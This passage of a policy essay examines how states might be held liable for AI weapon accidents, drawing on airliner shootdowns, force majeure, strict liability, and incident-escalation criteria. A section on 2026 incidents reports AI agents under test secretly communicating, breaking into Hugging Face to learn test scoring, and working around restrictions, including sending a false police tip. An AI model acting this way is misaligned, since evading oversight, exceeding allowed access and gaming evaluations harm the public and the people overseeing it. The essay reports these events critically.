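| Malfunction | The vehicles mistake two of State B's warships, passing lawfully through A's waters, for attackers and sink them | A may have broken no rule if it built and tested the fleet reasonably, but it has to prove this | A has probably broken the law, because thorough testing should have caught the fault |
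| Sabotage | State B corrupts the fleet's training data, and the vehicles fire on State C's naval centre and a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers | The answer depends on A's security and on whether its tests could have revealed the corruption | A has probably broken the law unless its security was very strong and the attack was unforeseeable |
| Encounter | A's vehicles approach B's and use sonar; B's jam it; A's fire warning shots; B's sink them | Both states probably acted unreasonably, because they should have foreseen such a chain | The same conclusion is easier to reach |

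Under objective reasonableness, a state must act in good faith and do what a reasonable state would do with the information it has. For an AI weapon, Deeks says this means training the system on enough good data, testing it in realistic conditions and reviewing whether it can comply with the laws of war. She thinks a reasonable state would go further by requiring very high confidence in the system's performance, having friendly hackers try to break into it and testing it against a hostile AI system. If governments disagree, she wants them to adopt abundance of caution, a higher standard that would make these extra steps compulsory.

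The higher standard borrows from the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against a serious risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is already a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate the most dangerous AI. But they acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is disputed, so it is a weak basis for holding a state liable.

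A better argument for the higher standard is that a government designing an autonomous weapon has years to think. The lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively suggested excusing some honest mistakes, but he had in mind a unit that must react at once. The excuse of haste does not cover a government's decisions about data and testing. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about Flight 17 when it faulted Russia for deciding to send the launcher, whatever its crew believed.

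Deeks also hopes that if states roughly agree in advance on who is responsible for such errors, injured states will react more predictably and fewer accidents will turn into wars. The airliner cases give this limited support, because governments had no agreed standard of care in 1983, 1988 or 2014, yet none of the three shootdowns led to war. The United States also did not attack Iraq after the mistaken strike on the *Stark* in 1987, the closest real precedent for the malfunction in Deeks's example. Britain and Russia avoided war in 1904 because Russia stopped its fleet and accepted an inquiry, months before anyone ruled on blame.

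Her practical advice fits the record better. She argues that after the sabotage, State A should contact State C immediately and might have to open its forensic records, because State C has no need to use force if it believes the explanation. After the malfunction, a reasonable state would switch the vehicles off and test them again.

### Force majeure and strict liability

A state that has broken a rule can still plead force majeure. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, argues that this plea should always fail for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

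Albader argues that a malfunction is foreseeable, because experts have warned of it for years and a semi-autonomous South African gun killed several soldiers in 2007. She considers hacking foreseeable too. She also argues that a malfunction is not beyond the state's control, since the state chose to deploy the weapon. She concedes that a hijacked system might make it materially impossible for a state to obey the law, but argues that the plea would still fail because a state that fields such a weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong.

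This last step does not describe existing law well. A state is usually understood to assume a risk expressly, by agreement or by clear implication, and deploying a weapon does not obviously do so in any of these ways. Albader's reasoning would also rule out a force majeure defence for nearly every weapon, although UN lawyers have accepted that the defence might cover bombs that fall from an aircraft in distress. She urges governments to write the rule down, and her argument is more convincing as a proposal for new law.

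Even if she is right, a government could still avoid responsibility. Under Deeks's reasonableness test, a careful state may not have committed a breach, so it would not need force majeure to excuse one.

Strict liability would close both routes, because the state would have to pay however careful it had been. Albader's model is the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, under which a launching state is "absolutely liable" for harm on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If a falling satellite destroyed an airliner, the launching state would owe compensation whether or not it was at fault, whereas after a missile strike the families could spend years arguing over what the crew believed. The lawyers Yaël Ronen and Rebecca Crootof have proposed strict liability for serious violations of the laws of war, but states have not adopted it.

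Strict liability under the space convention does not guarantee full payment. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The convention also separates payment from blame, a separation the United States and Iran had to improvise in 1996.

### Two plans for handling incidents

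Other writers focus more on what governments should do in the hours after an accident. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the rules that the United States and the Soviet Union set in the 1970s for unplanned encounters at sea. States would agree on basic guidelines for autonomous systems, ways to exchange information, and steps that would let both sides back down after an accident.

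The naval model worked well in one of the airliner cases, during the tense search for the wreck of Flight 007. But that agreement was between two forces that met often and expected to meet again, and it did not protect the airliner's passengers. A version for autonomous systems would probably help more with the encounter between two fleets that Deeks describes than with a strike on civilians.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, address an earlier step, deciding which AI incidents need an international response at all. They propose eight criteria, applied in order:

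1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing regulation exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
3. Does it belong to a short list that always requires escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
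5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will it do irreversible damage across borders?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger elsewhere?

An incident goes straight to international coordination if it is on the short list, or if it is severe and spreads across borders. Less serious incidents with wider implications lead to an alert, and the rest need no international response. In a trial of the criteria on ten incidents, five qualified for international coordination, two for an alert and three for neither.

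The criteria leave out intent because investigators can rarely establish it in the first days. The airliner cases support this choice, since governments still dispute what some of the crews believed. But the team both chose the ten incidents and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

One of the discarded cases was the Israeli army's reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets in Gaza. Gomez and colleagues do not propose a military exclusion, but their second criterion relies on laws that contain one. The criteria would probably exclude the Minab strike for the same reason, even if an inquiry found that Maven had chosen the school. The criteria would therefore miss the AI accidents most like the airliner cases.

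### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

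California sued OpenAI on 16 November (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which is similar to Albader's argument about governments and their weapons.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in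 detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report published on 4 December 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

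The pressure reported so far has fallen on the companies. Neither the lawsuit nor the planned investigations treat the United States as responsible for what American companies' agents did. Gomez and colleagues' criteria call for immediate international coordination when a developer loses control, and the Hugging Face break-in seems to qualify, but one American state and one European regulator acted separately. This is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a fatal accident, because nobody died and there were no bereaved families to answer to.

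### Which disasters led to agreements

OpenAI's phrase refers to an idea common in writing on AI policy, that a frightening but limited accident would push governments into an agreement. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, tested it against earlier disasters and found that an agreement was most likely when five conditions already held:

- a trusted international institution with technical expertise
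- clear evidence of the cause
- harm that crossed borders
- political incentives that favoured cooperation
- a solution ready to adopt

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant changed American regulation but led to no treaty, because the harm stayed in one country. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 and contaminated much of Europe, governments adopted two conventions within five months, one on early notification and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came two years after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, but scientists had warned of the danger in 1974, and the chemical company DuPont had since developed profitable substitutes. After COVID-19, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic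 agreement, and they disagreed about the pandemic's origin. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not join it.

The Option Space calls its findings a rough map. That is fair, because it drew the conditions from a few well-known cases and did not test them on others. The airliner cases offer such a test. In 1973, after Israel shot down the Libyan airliner, every condition except favourable politics was met, and France's proposed ban on such attacks still failed. Article 3 bis passed unanimously in 1984, after the Soviet Union shot down Flight 007.

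The main difference was political. The United States and its allies were campaigning against Moscow, and Moscow was willing to accept a ban that did not mention the Korean airliner. The fourth condition, favourable politics, therefore mattered most, and it is the hardest to recognise in advance. If analysts can identify it only after governments have signed, they cannot use it to make predictions.

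The other conditions also look weak for AI. The Option Space notes that no body has both technical expertise on AI and the diplomatic standing to convene rival powers. It also predicts that governments will argue over whether the model, its users or an attacker caused the harm.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

An AI accident could differ from a shootdown in several ways, and each would change how other states are likely to respond.

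| Difference | Punishment | Payment | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private developer's system caused the harm, not a soldier | Likelier for the company, less likely for its government | Likelier, from the company or its insurer | Easier for the government |
| The system can fail again | Likelier, as a ban or restriction | Little change | Harder after a second failure |
| The evidence is in logs that the operator holds | Less likely, or later | Less likely unless the operator opens the logs | Likelier |
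| The harm is spread thinly over many people | Less likely | Less likely | Often unnecessary, because nobody brings a claim |

The first difference is who was using the system. If an officer relies on a company's model to choose a target, the strike is still legally attributed to the state, but harm done by a company's own agents normally is not. The injured government might argue that the other state breached its duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for harm, which the International Court of Justice recognised in the Corfu Channel case in 1949, but it would have to prove that the state knew.

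Families might still receive money. After KAL 007 and MH17 were shot down, the airlines paid the families, while the Soviet Union and Russia paid nothing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that major insurers have begun to offer policies covering false statements by chatbots. Payment becomes less certain when several companies are involved. If a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

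The second difference is that a faulty AI system may still be running after an accident, possibly in many countries, which favours lasting restrictions. A shootdown is over in minutes, and most of the flight bans of 1983 expired within weeks. A government can ban a faulty AI system as a safety measure without having to call the ban a punishment. Azerbaijan did something similar when its airline stopped flying to Russian cities, at first for safety reasons. A state whose own forces use the system faces less pressure to stop using it. The Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026, while the Minab inquiry was still under way, according to an opinion article by Hudson.

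A second failure would be harder to excuse because the government would have had warning. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose when the US military introduced AI to its targeting there, and found no evidence that the software had reduced that harm. The rise does not prove that the software was the cause, but it would make a later error hard to describe as unforeseeable.

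The third difference probably matters most for denial, because a model's logs stay with whoever runs it, while the investigators of Flight 17 could work from fragments and bystanders' photographs. Cohen's *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario by the scholar Nathan Leys in which a Russian air-defence system shoots down a Turkish military aircraft and Moscow suggests that its autonomous monitoring may have malfunctioned. Turkey cannot check this, so Russia could disguise a deliberate attack as a fault. At Minab, by contrast, American officials blamed people instead of software, which also protected a system the Pentagon wanted to keep.

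Investigators can also settle a dispute faster with logs than with physical fragments. The recordings from the *Vincennes* contradicted its crew's account within weeks, but only because the Navy examined and published them. METR described the behaviour of more than a thousand OpenAI agents within about a month. Judges may be able to encourage disclosure by holding a government's silence against it, as the European Court did with Russia.

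Fourth, the victims of an AI accident may be hard to identify, so there may be nobody to make a claim. Airlines keep passenger lists, so each government quickly knows which of its citizens have died. Tran argues that private insurance works best where victims are identifiable and losses measurable, and suggests pooled funds, like those for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, as possible models for harder cases. The trials by Gomez and colleagues revealed a related problem with systems that assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent, but such a system would have rated each image as fairly minor.

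A lethal military error would usually have identifiable victims, so in this respect it would resemble the airliner cases more closely than most civilian AI accidents would. Identifying the dead can still take time, however, and four months after the Minab strike there was no complete list of them, according to 95.5 WSB.
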